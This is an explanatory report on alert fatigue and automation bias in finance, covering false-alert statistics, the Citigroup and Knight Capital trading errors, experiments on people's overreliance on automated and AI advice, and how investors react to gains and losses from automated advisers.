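Statisticians use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of good orders that trigger an alert, which is 2% in the invented example. Banks usually use it to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 99.5% in the same example. The industry figures that follow appear to use the banks' meaning.

Companies that sell monitoring software often repeat that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a blog post by one such company, Sanction Scanner, cites the consultancy McKinsey for the claim that banks act on only one or two alerts in a hundred. It also cites the research firm Everest Group for a finding that 2% to 4% are serious enough to report to the authorities. These second-hand figures don't quite agree, and the vendor benefits if the problem looks bad. An alert can also deserve investigation without leading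 to a report.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a month of live use in which three analysts handled alerts about suspected money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts. Under the existing rules, 61% of alerts were worthwhile and the rest were false. With a new model, and a language model that explained each alert, 89% were worthwhile.

The test was small, with three analysts over one month. If the analysts themselves judged which alerts were worthwhile, persuasive explanations could have raised the new system's score. The percentages also leave out the mules that neither system flagged.

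Reducing the number of alerts can mean missing more crime. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research, describes a machine-learning model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB. The model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. It missed the other 20%, though the older method may have missed some of those cases too.

False alarms seem to be more common when firms monitor their employees' messages. RegTech Analyst's *Why legacy surveillance tools are failing compliance teams* describes a vendor-backed survey of 16 financial firms, some of which said up to 99% of their alerts were false. According to A-Team Insight, whose parent company helped run the survey, one large institution scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1% of them, or about 5,500 a day. If 99% of those were false, staff would have to review them all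 to find about 55 real problems.

Recent figures for trade surveillance, in which staff look for signs of market abuse, are vague. The research firm Datos Insights interviewed executives at 20 banks and brokers for Eventus, a company that sells surveillance software. More than 70% of the firms reported that over a quarter of their alerts were false, according to the release published by Mondo Visione (2025). The share at any one of these firms could be 26% or 99%. *Survey Sees Compliance “Alert Fatigue”* (Lambert, 2025) reports the study's warning that the extra work could cause staff to miss important signals, but the published figures do not show how often this happens.

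A more precise count comes from Australia, though it is 13 years old. InvestorDaily's *ASIC lauds significant financial markets outcomes* (2013) reports that the country's markets regulator produced close to 21,000 trading alerts, made 94 enquiries and referred 35 matters for investigation. That is about one enquiry for every 223 alerts, close to the ratio in the invented example. But several alerts can concern the same trading, so the share of useful alerts was probably higher than this suggests.

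Surveys of banks confirm that false alerts create a lot of work, but don't give a false-alert rate. In 1LoD's *The 2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2025), which covers over 25 institutions, errors and false positives were among the two problems that banks most wanted new technology to solve. 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) finds that most of the cost and effort in market surveillance goes into the first review of alerts. Yet 93% of banks were confident or very confident of detecting future market abuse. Both can be true because software can flag nearly every real case and still produce mostly false alerts, as in the invented example, but detection also requires the reviewer to recognise the real case among the false ones.

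Some banks now use AI agents for the first review of alerts, according to the same 2026 survey. This spares analysts much of the tedious work, but if an agent wrongly closes an alert, a person may never see it.

All these figures concern staff who review other people's transactions or messages, whereas a warning about a trader's own order interrupts something she has just decided to do. To measure the precision of such warnings, a firm must record each override and find out whether the order was right. Citigroup's auditors found in August 2020 that managers of its European share-trading business were not monitoring whether overrides were appropriate, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

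### Soft and hard blocks at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket (a group of orders sent together) worth $444 billion, covering 349 different shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice describe how part of the basket reached the market.

Citigroup's order software compared baskets, and the orders within them, with fixed limits, and the trader could override only the soft blocks. These were the main limits for orders that, like this basket, went through the bank's trading algorithms:

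| What the software checked | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single order | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Size of a single order compared with average daily trading in the share | 30% | None |
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | None |

Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but often legitimate, and hard blocks suit orders that nobody on the desk should ever send. Between the two limits, the trader decides whether to send the order. A hard block also limits how much a trader can lose by overriding a soft one. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket.

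The hard block on single orders was a poor substitute because the error was spread over 349 orders. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, below the $2 billion limit. A second hard block stopped any order for more than 200 million shares. Together, the two blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion and let the other 291 through.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47–08:54 | After a client asks to sell futures on a world share index, the trader prepares to sell European shares to offset part of the bank's risk. |
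| 08:48 | The desk that monitors Citigroup's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave. |
| 08:54 | The trader types 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings. The trader overrides the soft blocks, then accepts a final confirmation showing about $196 billion. |
| 08:56:40–08:56:46 | The covering desk's monitoring screen receives 284 alerts about orders worth more than $25 million each. |
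| By about 09:02 | An index of European shares outside the UK is just over 4% below its previous close. |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk report and sees that something is wrong. |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the basket. The bank has sold $1.4 billion of shares. |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk about the orders. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later. |

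The trader checked the size of the order, but a missing data feed made the check useless. One field on the screen normally displayed the basket's value. Without a price from the feed, the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default of −1, instead of the actual unit price of about $7,700, and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and may have taken the minus sign to mean a sale. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

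The pop-up displayed only 18 of its 711 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screenfuls. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down first. The warning at the bottom of the list, about the basket's total value, should have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the total.

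Almost all these warnings were correct, so false alarms that morning can't explain the override, but past experience might. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning that some orders carried a price limit, and sent a $12.5 million basket with limits that should not have applied. The trader said that traders often saw this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, but the explanation suggests that people on the desk had learned to expect warnings that did not matter.

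On 2 May, market data was missing again, and one of the two tools for building the basket was unavailable. The trader may have assumed that these faults caused the warnings, especially after apparently confirming the right value. This is a guess, because the notices give much more detail about what the trader clicked than about why. But as in the invented example, an order entered while tools are failing deserves more suspicion than usual.

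The number of warnings can't explain why the trader accepted the final confirmation, which was a single box. It showed the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. If such a box appears before every order, and one order in 10,000 is wrong, clicking OK is almost always the right response, and people can easily come to treat it as part of placing an order.

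A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole error, whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London added the same limit on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the error. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The FCA (2024) says Citigroup did not dispute its findings.

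### How Citigroup's monitors missed the error

After the trader accepted the confirmation, the trading software rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets, and was left with 284 orders worth $189 billion. It began selling the shares in small pieces, on a schedule meant to last all day. Automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, after they had begun trading.

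One of these controls suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings. The increase made sense at the time because the lower threshold would have stopped many good orders. But nobody reviewed the change, and on 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA concluded that the 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

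Two teams could also have noticed the problem. The desk covering for absent colleagues usually monitored orders from outside clients and did not normally handle suspensions of the bank's own orders. It escalated none of the 284 alerts about large orders, although the screen showed that they all came from one trader on one desk. The absent colleagues' desk was also short of staff, with one post vacant for a year.

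The second team watched for signs of disorderly markets across the bank, but a filter in its software hid most of the alerts it needed. The regulators' notices are inconsistent about which alerts were hidden. The FCA's main narrative says that the filter hid all but eight of the "information alerts", the messages about large incoming orders. The PRA's summary says that it hid 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Each notice uses the other description elsewhere. The version in the PRA's summary is more likely to be right, because hiding 226 of 234 alerts leaves eight, while hiding all but eight of the 284 information alerts would have meant hiding 276.

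Filters are meant to protect staff from alert fatigue, so this one may have seemed helpful on ordinary days. But the team could not act on alerts the filter hid, and the eight that remained covered a small part of the orders' value.

While the orders were trading, clients asked the covering desk why the market had fallen. Its staff phoned other trading desks in the bank and checked newswires, though writers outside Citigroup could only have guessed at the cause. The desk's own monitoring screen had 284 alerts about very large sell orders. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but a sudden burst of selling on a British public holiday, when fewer people were trading, is a likely cause.

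The trader found the error partly by luck. According to the PRA, the trader had opened the risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report should have shown that the bank had an exposure of about $1.1 billion and would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, concentrated in European shares and growing rapidly. Staff on the covering desk learned of the bank's involvement only after the cancellation, when a senior manager told them.

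In May 2021, Citigroup's monitors missed an error because a software bug had disabled a check for duplicate orders, so they received no alert. The bank's system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, and the exchange noticed the problem first. By the time Citigroup stopped the system, it had generated more than a million orders.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital's software began producing messages about its error an hour and a half before any loss, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American markets regulator.

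In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders with that setting would activate it on the missed server.

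Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not test Power Peg afterwards. As a result, the function would keep sending orders once activated.

On 1 August 2012, Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. From about 8:01 a.m., these caused an internal system to send emails that named the order-routing software and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but staff generally did not read this type of message.

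When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges against it.

Senior staff saw large positions building up soon after the market opened. The main risk-monitoring screen did not produce automatic alerts or display the firm's limits, so anyone watching it had to know them from memory. It also fell behind during heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. The positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. That account also held trades from other sources, which made the cause hard to find.

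Staff then tried to fix the software while it was still trading, and nobody used the emails to diagnose the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Someone who had read the emails might have asked why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors.

### Volume, labelling, ranking and responsibility

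The number of messages was a bigger obstacle at Citigroup than at Knight. The Citigroup trader's one mistake produced 711 warnings, listed in the pop-up as separate problems with separate orders. A larger error therefore made the list longer without making the cause clearer. Knight's 97 emails arrived about once a minute, which one person could have handled. But ignoring them would be easier to understand if staff received hundreds of similar emails every morning.

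Labelling was the more serious problem at Knight, where nothing marked the emails as urgent. The phrase "Power Peg disabled" may even have reassured anyone who knew that the firm no longer used the function. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by monitoring the emails or by doing a simple second check on the installation. The second check would not have required anyone to understand a cryptic message.

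Poor ranking of warnings had already cost Citigroup money in May 2018. A client wanted to transfer 3.5 million shares from another bank, and Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Citigroup's monitoring software did not rank the rejections by size or urgency or show that they were related, and staff worked through them one by one. They resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

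The covering desk's failure to respond to the 284 alerts is better explained by unclear responsibility than by a failure to link related orders, because by 2022 staff could see that the alerts came from one trader. The arrangement for covering the absent desk was based on what the FCA calls a "general understanding", and the work differed from what the covering staff normally did. At Knight, a group received the emails, but nobody seems to have been responsible for reading them. The firm also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

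The person responsible for responding to a warning needs enough time to act. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening, so someone who understood the message could have prevented the entire loss. Citigroup's monitors received their first alerts when the orders were already entering the trading system, so they could have greatly reduced the damage, but only the checks before execution could have prevented it. The bank sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. If selling was steady, it would still have sold about $200 million, more than three times the intended amount, even if a phone call had led the trader to cancel within two minutes.

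Neither incident involved machine learning. Citigroup's software compared orders with fixed limits and split them up based on past trading volumes, while Knight's ran an obsolete function. A more accurate model might have given staff fewer false alarms beforehand, making them more likely to believe a real one. But detecting more errors could not have helped much on the day, because the existing software had already produced messages about both incidents.

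## How time pressure and workload affect checking

At two seconds a line, reading all 711 lines of Citigroup's pop-up would have taken about 24 minutes. Traders can rarely wait that long, because prices move and other work piles up. Someone in a hurry has to choose which outputs to check, and how thoroughly, without knowing which are wrong.

### When a check is worth the delay

Checking pays when:

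chance the output is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

The cost includes both the person's time and the delay, which may mean trading at a worse price.

In a hypothetical case, a trader approves orders proposed by software. One order in 100 contains an error, a two-minute check finds 60% of errors, and each error she catches saves $50,000. A check is therefore worth $300 on average (1% × 60% × $50,000). On a quiet morning, when each minute costs $100, the check costs $200 and she should make it. When prices are moving fast and each minute costs $400, the check costs $800 and she should approve the order without it. The break-even point is $150 a minute. So an error she misses on the fast morning doesn't prove she was careless.

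A shorter check may still be worthwhile. Suppose she can spend 20 seconds comparing the order's total value with the amount she meant to trade, and this finds 30% of errors. Even at $400 a minute, the comparison costs $133 and is worth $150.

A heavy workload raises the cost of checking because a check on one order delays the others. If a trader has ten orders waiting, handles them one at a time, and loses $100 on each for every minute it waits, a two-minute check on the first order costs $2,000. The same check would cost $200 if that order were the only one.

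But if a data feed has failed and 5% of orders contain errors, the two-minute check is worth $1,500, which justifies it even at $400 a minute. Order size is less useful than it seems for deciding whether to check, because mistakes and delays both usually cost more on larger orders.

The formula also assumes that a check never leads her to reject a correct order. Hurried checks sometimes will, so the formula should count the resulting loss with the other costs.

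### How people stop checking too soon

If the trader believes that only 0.5% of orders contain errors, she values the check at $150. That is less than the $200 it costs at $100 a minute, so she stops checking. Skipping a check saves $200 but loses an average of $300.

She could come to this belief through luck, since there is a 37% chance that 100 orders in a row contain no errors. Careful records could mislead her too. Her checks miss 40% of errors, so she would find about six of the ten errors expected in 1,000 orders. If she takes 0.6% as the error rate and multiplies it by 60% again, she values the check at $180 and stops checking. The correct value is $300, which is 0.6% of $50,000.

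Once someone stops checking automated output, they learn only about errors that come to light on their own, so they may underestimate the error rate for a long time.

### The flight simulations

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, studied whether people with an automated aid stop looking at the evidence themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone.

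Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
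| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall because they handled about 11 more of the other 88 events correctly. The total score counts every event equally, but in trading one missed error can cost more than an aid has saved on hundreds of routine orders.

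The students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they were not following it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. The trader in the invented case stops checking because she underestimates the error rate, but these students overestimated it and still failed to check instruments on the same screen. One possible reason is that they took part for course credit and had little to lose.

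Skitka considers two reasons people follow wrong instructions from an automated aid. They may act before looking at the other instruments, or they may look and then give the aid more weight. Extra time, for instance from a forced pause, should reduce errors among people who didn't look, but may do little for those who saw the conflicting evidence and discounted it.

All the students had the same set of tasks, so the experiment can't show how workload affects checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied the number of tasks. People in their experiment steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. They missed many of the software's failures, especially when it had been consistently reliable. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures.

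In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, and that both experts and beginners are prone to it.

A lighter workload would not prevent every failure to check. Later research found automation bias even when people had only one task. This may be because some output, such as an explanation of a price fall, is hard to verify.

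### Deadlines and AI advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then assessed the images again after a two-week break, this time with an AI estimate. In both sessions, they had a time limit for half the images.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm from the time limit. However, about 7% of the time, bad advice led experts to replace an estimate that had been right. The time limit did not make this more frequent, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest increase. It did make the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved closer to the AI's number.

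In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts' final estimates depended almost equally on their own earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's influence grew under the time limit, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. If the researchers had asked only yes-or-no questions, they might have seen no effect of time pressure on overreliance. Many trading decisions are about amounts, such as how many shares to sell, so a hurried trader might move towards a bad recommendation without fully accepting it.

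Other experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people follow advice more. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and one from 2022 in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to change their first answer and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time. It also describes an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, with about the same accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own view.

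People in a hurry may choose whatever takes the least effort, which could explain several of these results. They would accept a recommendation already on the screen if they had no view of their own, but stick with their own decision if they had already made one. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and they differ in their tasks and participants.

If the explanation is right, time pressure could make the same trader rely too much on software in one task and too little in another, because the fastest way to deal with a proposed order is to click "approve" and the fastest way to deal with an alert is to close it. Her average reliance across both tasks might show no effect, even though she was making more mistakes in each.

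### Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender"

In their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The concept is close to automation bias but covers a broader habit of letting AI replace one's own reasoning. They tested it in three experiments.

Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 parts if five machines take five minutes to make five parts. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and they were free to reject its answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each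 time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the second experiment, the last two columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, which makes the chatbot's effects look larger.

| Experiment | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
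| 3, no pay for accuracy or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, pay for accuracy and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. A fairer measure is the change in accuracy, which fell from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, so at least 31% of the answers that would have been right became wrong.

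People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave more wrong answers. This confidence could lead people to check less later.

#### The 30-second limit

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as participants without a limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%), but they were much worse at correcting them. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked at cases where people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Time pressure reduced the share of these cases in which people rejected its answer and found the right one from about 18% to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected its answer but still got the question wrong rose to 13.8%.

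In the checking formula, the time limit reduced the chance that a check finds the error. The same would be true for the trader in the invented case if a hurried two-minute check found only 20% of errors. The check would then be worth $100, which is too little to justify doing it even on a quiet morning.

In the pooled analysis, Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure increased cognitive surrender. They measured surrender there relative to successful corrections, which had become rare, so it could increase even though how often people followed wrong answers changed only slightly.

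People followed the chatbot's right answers 67.4% of the time under the time limit, compared with 80.3% without it. Hurried people may have rejected good advice, or some may have run out of time before entering an answer. The limit's effect on following right answers did not differ to a statistically significant degree from its effect on following wrong ones.

Relying on the chatbot made more sense under the time limit. Suppose it is right a share q of the time. Using the accuracy of the frequent users, consulting it beats working alone under the limit when:

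71.3% × q + 12.1% × (1 − q) > 32.6%

This is true when q is above about 35%. Without the limit, the chatbot would have to be right more than about 44% of the time. The calculation is approximate because the frequent users chose to consult the chatbot and may differ from the others. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally costly, so a trader should demand much higher accuracy if one wrong answer could cause a very large loss.

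#### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback together reduce cognitive surrender but do not eliminate it.

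The accuracy figures suggest, however, that pay and feedback improved participants' reasoning in general but did not better protect them from a wrong chatbot. Without the chatbot, pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell below those levels by about 12 percentage points without pay and feedback and by about 19 points with them. The wrong chatbot therefore spoiled at least 28% of the answers that would otherwise have been right without pay and feedback, and at least 29% with them. These estimates are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

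The experiment also can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer over their decisions but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. The evidence for that increase is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that people check better when they take longer to decide. In the checking formula, a larger possible loss justifies a longer check only if the extra time helps a person find errors.

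### Professionals and trading desks

Skitka's participants were students rather than pilots, and most of Shaw and Nave's were recruited online. Professionals may do better, though probably not by enough to eliminate the problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared practising tutors with Prolific participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong judgement without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. These figures include people who would have been wrong without the AI.

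Rosbach's pathologists also relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their own unaided estimates. But medical training does not prevent overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite an analysis that combined earlier studies of software that supports clinical decisions, and found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

Workload seems to matter in finance too. After FactSet added its AI tool, forecast accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts. Xue and colleagues could not tell whether those analysts checked the AI's output less often or less well.

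Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they usually are in a trader's work. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events. Someone whose software is wrong once in 1,000 orders has less reason to look for errors and may notice a smaller share of them. But a trader may spot an order thousands of times too large more easily than a student spots the mistake in a reasoning puzzle.

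Time pressure works differently on a trading desk than in an experiment. Participants in the second of Shaw and Nave's experiments had 30 seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. For a trader, delay usually costs more with every minute, and she can sometimes send part of an order while she checks the rest. She also learns more slowly whether she was right. Powell points out in *Cognitive surrender*, an article for investors, that feedback on an investment can take years.

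Hurried traders will therefore probably catch fewer of their software's errors, and busy staff monitoring it will probably miss more of its failures. The percentages from studies of pathologists, students and online participants are poor estimates of how often this happens on a trading desk. The formula can still help a firm decide when to check, but the firm needs its own figures for how often the software is wrong and how many errors a hurried check finds.

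## What people do after an automated system gains, loses or fails

Investors find out slowly whether an automated system works, because every result reflects luck as well as the system's quality. After only a handful of gains and losses, they have to decide whether to keep the system, override some of its decisions or abandon it.

### How much a month of results reveals

Suppose a sound trading program gains 6% a year on average, with a volatility of 15%. It gains an average of 0.5% a month, but monthly results typically differ from that by about 4.3 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, the program loses money in 45% of months, while a bad program that loses 6% a year on average, with the same volatility, still makes money in 45% of months.

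An investor who thinks she is equally likely to have either program should change that estimate very little after one month. By Bayes' rule, a losing month lowers the probability that her program is sound from 50% to 45%, and a winning month raises it to 55%. Even a 10% loss in one month, which would be rare for either program, lowers the probability only to 37%.

| Time | Chance that the sound program is down, or that the bad one is up |
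|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% |
| 1 year | 34% |
| 5 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 10% |

The chance would take about 17 years to fall to 5%. Few people will wait that long, and the program or the market will probably have changed by then.

A malfunction is much better evidence that a program is faulty than a loss is. If a faulty program sends a duplicate order one day in ten and a sound one does so one day in 1,000, a single duplicate raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 99%. Abandoning a program after one duplicate order may therefore be reasonable, though doing so after one bad month probably isn't.

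Gains can be even more misleading if a program wins often and occasionally loses a lot. Waqar (2026), in *AI bots promise profits while you sleep, but risks remain wide awake*, gives the example of a bot that wins $100 on each of nine trades and loses $2,000 on the tenth. It has a 90% success rate but has lost $1,100 overall. If each trade has a 90% chance of winning, about 35% of customers would win all of their first ten trades and see no sign of the problem.

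### Abandonment after errors and loyalty after losses

The classic evidence that people abandon automated systems after seeing them make mistakes comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

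Abandoning the model was a mistake because it was more accurate, which the researchers could check by comparing many forecasts with known outcomes. An investor who abandons a trading program after a loss usually has no such comparison, and leaving may or may not be a mistake.

Packin (2019) found more loyalty to automated advisers in a survey described in LeCompte's *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors*. The survey collected 800 responses from four groups. Each group imagined investing either 15% or 60% of their savings on the recommendation of either a reputable stockbroker or a reputable automated adviser. Respondents rated their confidence that the recommendation was the best possible. They then learned that it had led to a significant loss, and rated how comfortable they would be trusting the same source again. The automated adviser scored higher than the broker both before and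 after the loss.

This does not contradict the forecasting experiments, because trust in the automated adviser could have fallen sharply after the loss and still have been higher than trust in a broker who had also lost money. Dietvorst et al. compared people who had seen the model make mistakes with people who had not, which is a better test of the effect of errors. In addition, Packin's respondents had not lost any money themselves, and it is easier to say you would trust an adviser again than to leave your savings with it.

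Later experiments with money at stake have not settled whether people avoid algorithms. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues in which investors were more willing to hand decisions to an algorithm than to a person. Another 2022 experiment, by Germann and Merkle, found no strong evidence either way.

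Gaudeul and Giannetti studied a decision closer to the one real users face. Their participants traded shares for three weeks. They had access to an algorithm in one of the first two weeks, then chose whether to adopt it in the third. According to Lambrecht and colleagues, this choice depended mainly on how participants' results with the algorithm compared with their results alone. That is the right comparison, but one week of trading with the algorithm and one without is very little evidence.

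People can also chase gains. Lambrecht and colleagues describe an earlier experimental study, which two of them co-wrote, on platforms where investors can copy one another's trades. Many participants copied people who had succeeded by taking a lot of risk. The researchers suspect that investors would choose automated advisers the same way, favoring the riskiest programs after a period of strong returns.

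### Robo-advice and market falls

A robo-adviser asks clients about their goals and attitude to risk, then recommends or runs a portfolio for them. *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025) describes a study by Bianchi and Brière that followed 38,000 French investors for five years. Employees who used the robo-adviser in their savings plan adjusted their portfolios more often and earned higher returns. People who choose robo-advice may be better investors anyway, so Bianchi and Brière also looked at employees who showed interest in the service but never signed up.

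Other studies of client accounts have found that people chase recent price trends less after adopting robo-advice. They might therefore also be less likely to sell after a market fall, but the evidence is indirect. Account records are also hard to interpret in a crash, because a client may sell after losing faith in the service or for an unrelated reason, such as losing her job.

The ten-week experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues avoids this problem by creating artificial market falls. In 2022, 742 people in the UK each received a hypothetical £50 to invest and could change their portfolio once a week. The researchers later paid 100 of them whatever their portfolio was worth. They had randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

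- people who invested without help;
- people who received weekly advice from an algorithm and had to carry it out themselves;
- people for whom the algorithm carried out its advice by default, unless they overrode it.

The algorithm based its advice on each person's choice among five lotteries, which showed how much risk they would accept. One asset lost 10% every week, like cash during extreme inflation. Two risky assets each had a one-in-three chance of nearly tripling and otherwise lost 90%, and they never rose in the same week. A fourth asset, available from week seven, gained 20% in two weeks out of three and lost 64% in the third. A mixture of the other three did better whatever happened, although the fourth looked attractive.

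| Result | No help | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People holding only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| People who visited the website in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Share of money in the inferior fourth asset, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| How often people's portfolios moved in the right direction, weeks 2–10 | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

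The last row shows how far each person's portfolios fell short of the best ones for their attitude to risk, expressed as a guaranteed sum of money worth the same to them. Default advice reduced this loss by about £7.45, or 15% of people's starting money, compared with no help. Some of the remaining £2.55 may not have been a real loss, because one choice among five lotteries is a rough measure of someone's attitude to risk, and a person who overrode the algorithm may have judged their own preferences more accurately.

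The large difference in cash holdings does not show that people stayed loyal to the algorithm. People in the default group who did nothing remained invested, while in the other two groups all the money started in the cash-like asset and stayed there until someone moved it. For the most cautious participants, the algorithm recommended keeping 93% in that asset from week four, so moving the rest into it was a small change.

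Weeks in which all the risky assets fell together provide better evidence of how people react to losses. Participants knew that each week's outcome was independent of the last, so a fall was no reason to doubt the advice. Yet people in the default group who visited the website after such a week departed further from the algorithm's portfolio. The extra departure was equivalent to starting with the advised portfolio and moving about 16% of the money from one asset to another.

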